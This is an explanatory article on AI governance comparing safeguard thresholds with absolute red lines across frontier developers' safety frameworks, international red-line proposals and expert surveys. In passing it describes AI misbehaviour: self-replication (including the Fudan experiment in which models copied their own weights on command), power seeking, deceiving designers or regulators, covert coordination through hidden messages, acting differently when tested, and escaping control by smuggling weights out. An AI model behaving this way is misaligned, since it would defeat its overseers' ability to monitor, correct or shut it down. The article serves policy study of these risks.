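# Safeguard thresholds and absolute red lines in AI development

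## What separates a safeguard threshold from an absolute red line

AI developers and governments have begun to write rules that set in advance when work on an AI model must stop. Most of these rules are safeguard thresholds, which allow a developer to continue past a stated level of capability or risk only with specified protections in place. A few are absolute red lines, at which training or deployment must stop regardless of what protections exist. Both kinds appear in legislation, in proposals to prohibit superintelligence (AI that exceeds human performance across most cognitive domains), and in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

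### How developers build, test and protect a model

A frontier model is a large network whose weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and content filters. It may deploy the resulting system internally, for use among its own staff, before or without any public release. It can release the model by offering access through a website or a programming interface,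 or by publishing the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

A dangerous-capability test is meant to show whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls such tests frontier capability assessments. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes why testing is difficult for biological weapons. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Testers can instead have volunteers attempt the hardest steps using a pathogen that does not spread among humans, or have a human expert play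 the part of the model over chat to learn where advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024 were cheaper sets of exam questions in biology and chemistry. A poor score on these is reassuring, but a good score proves little because answering questions is much easier than guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure.

Testers can also miss a capability that other prompts, more training or better tools would have brought out. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) point out that tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so decisions based on them need large safety margins. The problem has since grown because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

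Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from doing harm. Developers can change the model itself by removing hazardous material from its training data, training it to refuse harmful requests, or trying to make it "unlearn" a subject. Outside the model, they can filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Securing the weights is also a safeguard, because anyone who steals them can train the refusals away. Developers layer these measures because each has known weaknesses. For example, users still sometimes get past refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

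### The four parts of a stop rule

Any rule that can stop work on a model has a trigger, a required response, an exit condition, and someone who decides.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of trigger, the condition that sets a rule off. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to measure, and to forecast before training starts, but it is a rough proxy for danger. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm directly. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give examples from older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more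 than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks with anything like that precision, so Koessler et al. recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Capability thresholds are the most common kind. With outcome thresholds, a newer variant, developers start from an intolerable result and assess whether the model uniquely enables some route to it.

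The required response is what the developer must then do, such as run more tests, add filters, hold back a release or halt training. The exit condition states what must be true before a stop ends and who must confirm it. The company's executives, its board, an outside auditor or a regulator may decide whether the trigger has fired and whether the response is good enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, NVIDIA's framework requires higher-level approval as the risk score rises. A business unit leader approves at the fourth of five levels and an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee, at the fifth. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the choice weighs one group's benefits against harms to others.

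### The two pure forms

With those parts in hand, the two kinds of rule come down to a line each.

- Safeguard threshold: if capability reaches *c*, proceed only with safeguards *S*.
- Absolute red line: if capability reaches *c*, stop for every *S*.

Under a safeguard threshold, a developer whose model has reached the specified capability level may proceed if the risk remaining after safeguards is no greater than the rule tolerates. Under an absolute red line, the developer may not proceed, however small that risk is. Inventing a much better filter therefore brings a developer closer to resuming work only under a safeguard threshold.

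With a safeguard threshold, developers can respond to a failed evaluation by adding safety measures. Koessler and her co-authors draw the usual decision process as a loop: evaluate the model, compare the result with the threshold, and if the answer is "no-go", add safety measures and evaluate again. An absolute red line does not allow for this second attempt. Its closest precedents are the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) interprets these bans as treating some risks as intolerable in every case, however they are mitigated.

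A developer whose model has crossed a red line can still get back below it by removing the capability, so that the model no longer reaches *c*, unless the rule forbids this. This makes "unlearning" hard to classify. It is a safeguard if it only suppresses the capability, but if it removes the capability, the red line no longer applies. Current unlearning methods often turn out to be fragile, so a carefully drafted red line would have to state what counts as evidence of removal.

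### If-then commitments and tripwires

Safeguard thresholds have also been called if-then commitments. In late 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a primer on the idea in the same period, and Karnofsky had worked with METR on it that year. His Carnegie primer of September 2024 gave the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. Karnofsky used the term "if-then commitments" and credited it to another paper, and Bengio and colleagues had used it in *Science* in May 2024.

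Part of the appeal was political. People who expected dangerous capabilities within a year or two could sign the same commitment as people who thought they would never arrive, because the sceptics would expect it to require little of them beyond testing.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing tripwires, which are capabilities that could pose serious catastrophic risk and so trigger strong, possibly expensive mitigations. Each tripwire should have a plausible account of how it would lead to harm, and the potential damage should be very high. As a guide, Karnofsky suggests a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability should also be one that might arrive fairly soon, and it should be defined precisely enough to guide a "limit eval",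 the hardest test for it that anyone could run in practice. If a model passed the limit eval, no practical test could then offer reassurance, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability.

Karnofsky's remaining criterion is that the mitigations should be hard. If an easy fix exists, a developer can apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible, without needing a commitment. Tripwires are therefore for risks that are difficult to protect against but worth planning for. His scheme has no separate category for a capability that no protection could ever make acceptable, and would leave the developer waiting in that case.

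The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) broadly defines thresholds as "predefined notions of risk that indicate when additional action is warranted" and describes two types, applied in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer deployed the model without additional safeguards. An acceptable development or deployment threshold is met if, with safeguards in place, the developer can safely deploy the model or train it further. In these terms, an absolute red line is an enabling capability threshold beyond which no safeguards would make it acceptable to proceed.

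### The forms in between

Real rules seldom match either pure form. Karnofsky's example shows how a safeguard threshold can halt development in practice. He wrote that if a developer cannot put the mitigations in place, it should not deploy "or even store" the model until it can, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. The rule still permits work with adequate safeguards, but work stops because none are available. The halt can last a week or forever, depending on the state of safety engineering.

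A default stop reverses the starting position, so work may not begin or continue until the developer has shown that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues argued for this burden of proof on the ground that regulators cannot treat coming frontier systems as safe by default. They proposed that developers submit safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, like those manufacturers already make in aviation and medical devices. Safeguards still matter as part of that evidence, but if the evidence is weak, the developer may not proceed.

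A temporary moratorium stops work until a set date. A rising limit caps some quantity, typically training compute, and raises the cap on a schedule so that safety work has a chance to keep pace. Neither needs a dangerous capability to trigger it, and neither ends because someone has built a better safeguard.

Some limits rise even though no increase is scheduled. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two baselines for measuring a model's risk. A fixed baseline compares the risk with the world at a set point, such as 2023, while a marginal baseline counts only what the model adds to tools already available. A fixed baseline may put a cautious developer at a disadvantage if its competitors are less careful. A marginal baseline permits "risk creep", in which each release adds a little risk and none exceeds the limit by itself, but the total grows. The limit *c* then stays the same on paper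 while the level of danger it represents rises.

### One model under each rule

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model in January. Under the trigger *c* in its jurisdiction, which uses Karnofsky's illustrative figures, the model must be able to coach someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, to a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic biological weapon. In February, volunteers coached by the model complete harmless proxy tasks about as often as volunteers coached by a human expert, and everyone agrees that the model has reached *c*. That month, an outside red team (testers who play the attacker) breaks the model's filters in an afternoon. By June, the same team has tried for weeks to break them and failed, and security reviewers are satisfied with the protection of the model's weights.

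Under a safeguard threshold, the developer holds the model back from February to June, a de facto halt, and then releases it. Under a default stop, the developer also waits, but in June it must persuade a reviewer about every serious risk, including the pathogen. A one-year moratorium that began in January blocks the June release even though the safeguards work, and it would allow release the following January even if they had never worked. Under a rising compute limit, the February test does not matter. If training the model took three times the compute allowed this year and the limit doubles annually, the developer should not have trained it this year but could lawfully do so in two years, when the limit will be four times as high. An absolute red line keeps the model off the market permanently.

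The table sets out the release decision for each rule, and adds the case in which the February test had come back unclear.

| Rule | Test result unclear | Reaches *c*, safeguards fail | Reaches *c*, safeguards pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard threshold | Release, unless the rule has a safety margin | Wait (de facto halt) | Release |
| Default stop | Wait | Wait | Release, if the full safety case succeeds |
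| One-year moratorium | Wait for the date | Wait for the date | Wait for the date |
| Rising compute limit | Depends on the year's limit | Depends on the year's limit | Depends on the year's limit |
| Absolute red line | Release, unless the rule has a safety margin | Stop | Stop |

The middle columns show why an outsider may be unable to tell a safeguard threshold from a red line while safeguards are failing, because the model stays unreleased under both and only a working safeguard would reveal the difference. When the test is unclear, the absolute red line allows release and the default stop does not, even though the red line is supposedly the strictest rule in the table, because a red line blocks release only when there is enough evidence that someone has crossed it.

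In 2025 several developers released models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. They responded to this uncertainty as if the models had crossed the threshold, which moves a safeguard threshold some way towards a default stop.

### What people mean by "red line"

Writers use "red line" for nearly every rule in the table. Bengio and colleagues ask companies to name the safety measures they will take if testers find "red-line capabilities" in their systems, which describes a safeguard threshold. Jackson and colleagues use the phrase both ways within a few paragraphs. They trace it to the weapons bans, then apply it to laws such as California's SB 53. They say this law requires developers to assess risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage and to publish their assessments and mitigation plans. A developer can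 meet those requirements without stopping anything.

A safeguard threshold can also be reworded so that it sounds more like a red line. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* restates Karnofsky's formula so that development or deployment "must be halted until mitigations Y are put in place". Karnofsky's version required the mitigations and treated delay as a fallback, whereas the essay puts the halt first. In both versions, working mitigations would end the halt. The distinction therefore depends on whether words such as "unless" or "until" introduce a condition, and on what that condition is. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They added that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep risk below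 the thresholds. That last promise is a safeguard threshold that can end in a de facto halt. It resembles an absolute red line, but it applies only if mitigations fall short.

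## Which capabilities and behaviours have been proposed as red lines

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 each set their own thresholds, but other groups have proposed red lines that would bind every developer. These proposals overlap mainly on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that copy or improve themselves. Many of the proposed lines are not absolute, because they allow the activity once a human has approved it or a safeguard is in place.

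### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Western and Chinese scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines, which appear in the IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*.

| Line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | Trigger | Condition or qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
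| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability | Capability | Allowed with explicit human approval and assistance |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence | Behaviour | Only if "unduly" |
| Weapon development | Help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Capability | Design help must be substantial |
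| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | Capability | Only attacks it executes autonomously |
| Deception | Mislead designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Capability | Only if it does so consistently |

Only the red line on replication and improvement has an explicit exemption. The qualifiers on the others set thresholds, but they do not let anyone authorise a system to exceed them. The deception line protects the other four because tests for an ability would be worthless if a system could reliably hide it.

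The wording covers AI systems rather than models, so safeguards can affect whether a line is crossed. A model might be able to design a pathogen while the system around it, including its filters, gives no usable help. Read literally, that system does not cross the weapons line as long as its filters work. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) take a stricter view in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They define a red line by unacceptable model capabilities "regardless of any mitigations", and treat the Beijing statement as the most relevant source on red lines.

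The five lines supply only one of the four parts of a stop rule, the trigger. They do not specify what a developer must do with a system that has crossed a line, what would end a stop, or who would decide disputed cases. The statement does put the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, so an unclear test result would count against the developer, as it does under a default stop.

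On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The account describes a ban on developing systems that are able to seek power, whereas the statement's red line covers systems that actually seek it. The ban described in the account would cover many more systems, including some that would never seek power.

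### What counts as human approval

The exemption for human approval is hard to apply once AI systems do much of the work of building AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A manager who authorises a month of automated experiments has explicitly approved them, but may understand very little of what the AI agents then do.

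After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer and colleagues proposed two thresholds and the safeguards that developers should have ready by the time they reach each one. A developer reaches the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should fully understand how they train and test their systems and why they believe the systems are safe. They should also have tools to catch agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

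The second threshold covers AI agents that could rapidly improve themselves or other systems, for example within a year, until those systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. By this point, developers should be quickly disclosing new catastrophic risks to their home governments. Developers' security should also stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the software and stop AI systems from smuggling it out.

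Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so reaching one would not require anyone to stop. Their paper starts from a prohibition with an exemption and ends with a list of protections that would help define the exemption. Others want stricter rules for the same danger, including a waiting period for AI that builds AI and a ban on superintelligence.

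### Testing for uses, capabilities and behaviour

The World Economic Forum (2025) applies the term "red lines" both to harmful human uses of AI and to harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Many proposed lines concern capabilities instead. Self-replication can fall under any of these headings: a criminal group ordering a model to spread across rented servers is a use, the model's ability to do so is a capability, and the model copying itself without an order is a behaviour.

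Because the same model might be lawful in another use, inspectors enforcing a red line on uses would look at how an organisation has connected the model to other systems and what it has authorised the model to do. For a ban on AI choosing military targets, they would want logs showing who confirmed each strike, how long that person took and how often they refused.

A capability test can take place in a laboratory before release. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of the model, so they can fairly give it instructions and good tools. For cyberattacks, they can run an agent on a simulated network. Jackson and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's "cyber ranges" as an example of evaluations that are closer to real-world conditions than ordinary benchmarks.

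To test for behaviour, testers give the system an ordinary task, leave an opportunity to misbehave within reach, such as an unguarded password, and watch what happens. One clear case of misbehaviour is enough to show that the system has crossed the line, but a system that recognises the test can pass by behaving well. Monitoring live use partly avoids that problem, but the harm may have started by the time monitors see the behaviour. A capability line would stop the developer sooner, but it would also stop systems that would have behaved well.

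### The Global Call and the Athens Roundtable

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories, who include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They did not specify the lines, but said they should "build upon and enforce" existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. Those commitments are mostly safeguard thresholds, so an agreement that enforced them would mostly require safeguards, even if it called these requirements red lines.

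According to the news report *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, the campaign also gave examples of possible bans, including ones on AI in nuclear command and control, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and malicious cyber use. A ban on AI that impersonates humans would apply only where nobody discloses that it is AI, and a ban on self-replication and significant self-improvement would exempt cases with explicit human authorisation. Another would prohibit developing systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. This ban amounts to requiring a safeguard, because a developer could comply by building a reliable off switch, which testers could check with shutdown drills.

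The Future Society, a nonprofit that co-launched the call, gathered 76 experts from 16 countries, including representatives of frontier AI companies and national AI safety institutes, for a closed session of its Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, records red lines that had notable support there, though not full consensus. The table covers most of them.

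| Line | Trigger | Response | What would make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, suicide or violence | Behaviour | Prohibit | Nothing stated |
| "Superhuman persuasion" | Capability | Bar from public release | Nothing stated |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Capability | Keep out of publicly deployed systems | Nothing stated |
| Real-time updating of a model's own weights | Technique | Ban outright | Nothing stated |
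| Covert coordination through hidden messages | Capability | Ban deployment | Nothing stated |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Behaviour | Install guardrails that block the answers | Working guardrails |
| Access to sensitive national or company data | Use | Keep the data isolated from the model | A rigorous security audit |
| Control of power, water or financial systems | Use | Limit or prohibit | A human carries out the AI's recommendation |
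| Selecting or attacking human targets | Use | Prohibit | Meaningful human control |
| Launching nuclear weapons autonomously | Use | Prohibit internationally | Nothing stated |
| Deciding criminal sanctions | Use | Prohibit | AI may influence a decision that humans review |
| Political surveillance | Use | Prohibit | Nothing stated |

The line on military targets is a safeguard threshold because it requires a human to confirm each strike. It is difficult to enforce because, as participants warned, it will always be hard to verify whether the human is exercising judgement or merely approving whatever the machine proposes.

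The report's proposed line for weapons of mass destruction relies on guardrails to block dangerous answers. But in the discussion of critical infrastructure, participants argued that no guardrail can stop every user who tries to get around it, and gave this as a reason to keep AI away from the controls. If that argument is right, it applies at least as strongly to pathogens.

The ban on real-time weight updates is probably the easiest to check because it names a specific technique. An inspector could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start and end of a week. The ban would miss other routes to AI-driven improvement, since a model with fixed weights can still write the code and run the experiments for its successor. Participants acknowledged that such improvement has already begun, which makes any particular limit on it look arbitrary. For persuasion, it is difficult to decide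 how much influence counts as "material". Participants suggested comparing what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI, and what the AI achieves without them.

None of the red lines includes a condition for lifting it. Participants discussed a system in which governments would set acceptable risk levels and licensed private bodies would check whether developers meet them. A developer that failed could lose its licence to operate.

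### Yellow and red lines in the Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, took a more graduated approach in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. A yellow line is an early-warning indicator and a red line is an intolerable threshold. Together they define three zones. In the green zone, the developer deploys the model as usual and keeps monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer strengthens safeguards and controls deployment more tightly. In the red zone, the developer suspends development, deployment or both.

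The yellow line is a safeguard threshold. The red line is absolute only if the developer compares it with the model's capabilities rather than with the risk that remains after safeguards.

The laboratory tested leading models of the time in seven areas and reported that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research either, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The results are more than a year old and do not cover current models, but they do show an advantage of having two lines, since a developer can act before it reaches the point where it must stop.

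### What experts think of red lines

The survey by Schuett and colleagues is the broadest measure of support. In September and October 2024, 166 of 379 invited experts took part. Most of those invited were members of the OECD's network of AI experts. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, so the number of answers varied.

| Statement | Mean rating | Answers |
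|---|---|---|
| There should be red lines | 1.01 | 147–150 |
| Red lines should determine whether to pause development | 0.93 | 137–139 |
| Red lines should determine whether to withdraw or shut down a deployed system | 1.07 | 137–139 |
| After crossing a red line, a company should pause until its system no longer exceeds it | 1.27 | 115–118 |
| After crossing a red line, a company should notify an independent public body | 1.35 | 115–118 |
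| After exceeding a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, a company should pause | 0.83 | 115–118 |

Respondents were more willing to demand a pause at a red line than at a capability threshold with no adequate safeguards, even though the developer has to wait in both cases. Part of the gap may come from the survey's definition of red lines as marking *unacceptable* capabilities, which largely implies that the developer should pause. The question was also about red lines in general, and people can agree that there should be some without agreeing on any particular one. Three of the 45 participants in a parallel public consultation named self-replication as a red line.

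Researchers were more divided over a red line for automating AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so previously, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. They still disagreed over whether red lines were a good response, though almost all favoured transparency measures such as mandatory reporting. The interviewers defined a red line loosely, as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, so the doubts apply to safeguard thresholds as well as absolute stops.

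Even supporters saw practical obstacles. A forecasting researcher said the line is hard to specify because a benchmark score, though easy to measure, becomes a less reliable indicator of the danger over time, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger itself but is very hard to measure. Jackson and colleagues find a similar weakness in existing thresholds for biological weapons, where "meaningful uplift" describes the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

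A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Secrecy would add to the problem, as half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house rather than release them.

Another worry was that a red line could come too early and block useful work, or too late to have any effect. One researcher at a frontier company thought that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Their crudeness is also a reason to want them, because a crude rule is harder to argue around.

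The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, many of whom they found through workshops and personal recommendations. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

### The self-replication claims

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and his colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published a paper titled "Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line". They tested two models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They gave each model command-line access to the computer that held its weights and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

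The technology news site BGR (2025) reported the result with the "big caveat" that the models had followed orders. Under the Beijing statement, that caveat may determine whether the models crossed the red line. The experimenters had explicitly approved the copying and supplied the tools, so on one reading the models did nothing that the line forbids. On another reading, the line concerns what a system is *able* to do without help, and a model that needs only a single command is close to having that ability. The experiment tested a capability and could not show whether either model would copy itself without the order.

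It also left out the harder parts of an escape, since the model already had access to the weights and the copy ran on the same machine. Clymer and colleagues, including Pan, worry about an AI agent that gets its software out onto the internet, acquires resources and keeps improving itself.

Development did not halt. Anyone could already download the Meta and Alibaba models, and no authority existed to rule on whether they had crossed the red line for self-replication. Both companies released successors in April 2025. In July, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for self-replication against its own red line and placed most of them in the green zone.

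## How a safeguard requirement becomes a halt when no safeguard is good enough

Most of the rules that can stop a frontier developer today are safeguard thresholds the developer wrote for itself. OpenAI had to act on one in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest capability level in its framework.

### From threshold to halt

When testers find that a model has reached a capability level, or cannot rule out that it has, the framework requires a standard of protection for that level. The developer compares its safeguards with the standard. If they fall short, the developer stops the work that the standard covers until a later comparison shows that the safeguards meet it.

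In symbols, let R(*c*, *S*) be the risk that remains when a model of capability *c* operates under safeguards *S*, and let T be the greatest risk that the framework tolerates. The developer may proceed only if at least one set of safeguards available to it satisfies

R(*c*, *S*) ≤ T.

If no available set of safeguards is good enough, the developer must stop. Safeguards that exist only as research proposals do not count, so whether the developer must stop can change from month to month even if the model stays the same.

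The comparison can fail for two reasons. The developer may know the standard but be unable to meet it, for example because a red team keeps getting past its filters. Engineers then have to improve the safeguards before work can resume. Or nobody may have written the standard yet, in which case T has no value and no safeguard can pass. That halt can end much sooner, because the developer only has to write the standard, and can do so knowing how well its existing safeguards perform.

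### Three ways out

The developer can build a safeguard that meets the standard. Waiting is expensive, so a company that expects to reach a threshold has a reason to start early. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force when the Astra case began, commits the company to start work on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

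A developer can also change what counts as an adequate safeguard. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this hardly sets a standard, since sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous capability.

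The framework narrows the phrase somewhat by requiring OpenAI to choose, for each safeguard, a way of measuring how well it works and a score it must reach. But the company makes these choices for each deployment. If it picked the passing score after seeing the result, outsiders would have no earlier figure to hold it to.

One clause allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model that has High or Critical capability (the framework's two danger levels) in that area but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The clause applies the marginal baseline, so it carries the same danger of risk creep. A halt could end because a competitor released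 a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

The remaining way to end a halt is to revise the policy by raising the capability level, dropping a category or removing the requirement to halt. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, saying that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. No model was on hold at the time, but after the change persuasive ability alone could no longer trigger a halt under the framework.

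A company can reasonably revise its thresholds and required safeguards, because it will get some details wrong when it sets them years before anyone has built a model near the threshold. But outsiders may not be able to tell a sensible correction from a convenient one, especially if the company makes it while the existing rules are holding up a valuable model.

At OpenAI, the same people control whether safeguards are judged sufficient, whether the remaining risk is accepted, and whether the framework changes. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without it. Changes to the framework go through the same process. The main check is a board committee that can demand information,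 and the board may reverse a decision.

### How developers word the halt

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risk below their thresholds, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares these policies and lists which developers set conditions for halting development, deployment or both.

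| What the policy could halt | Developers |
|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

Only half of the twelve policies covered both development and deployment, as the Seoul promise does, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. A company that commits to halting only deployment can keep training a dangerous model and using it internally. Naver and NVIDIA had conditions for halting even though METR did not count either as having capability thresholds, so a halt clause does not have to start with a capability test.

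The policies also differ in what has to happen before work stops. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold "and cannot be mitigated". Under both this policy and the Seoul promise, stopping depends on concluding that mitigation has failed, and a company that is still trying new mitigations can put off that conclusion for a long time. OpenAI's clause for its Critical level halts development first and lets it continue once the company has specified suitable safeguards.

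Meta's trigger is also narrow because it depends on how far the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If an attacker could do the same with existing tools, the model might not reach the threshold, even though the attack would be just as harmful.

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". They cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Because the levels describe risk without mitigation, the company must ask what protection would be enough when a model reaches one. METR counted DeepMind among the developers with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

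Magic, a developer of coding models, described illustrative capability levels that would require strong mitigations. It promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models. That promise could delay a release if a test was unfinished, even if the safeguards were ready. Amazon's commitment gives less reason to wait. When a model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", wording that implies such safeguards will be available.

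OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, written to meet its obligations under California and EU law. It describes its top tier for cyberattack capability in almost the same words as the Critical level. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further mitigations bring the risk down. If the risk is acceptable, it may approve continued development and internal use. The blunter instruction to halt development at Critical comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as its own approach to the most serious risks and which can go beyond what the law requires.

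### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The Preparedness Framework tracks three areas of capability. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
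| Cybersecurity | Automates complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, over several months |

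When a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI may keep developing it with suitable security controls, but may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk. If the model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs protection against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale, because a model that could break out of its test environment could disable the means of detecting every other risk.

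At the Critical level, the protection must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. For all three areas, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The halt clause uses the word "specified", so it lasts until someone has written down what adequate protection would be. A separate rule in the framework requires safeguards that actually reduce the risk enough during development, so work can then continue only under protection that meets the standard. If OpenAI had written the standard before any model came near Critical, the halt clause would never have applied, but the company would still have needed adequate safeguards.

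In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. The framework's appendix lists practices for protecting High models, such as strict access controls, independent security audits and red-team attempts to break the defences, but has no equivalent list for Critical models.

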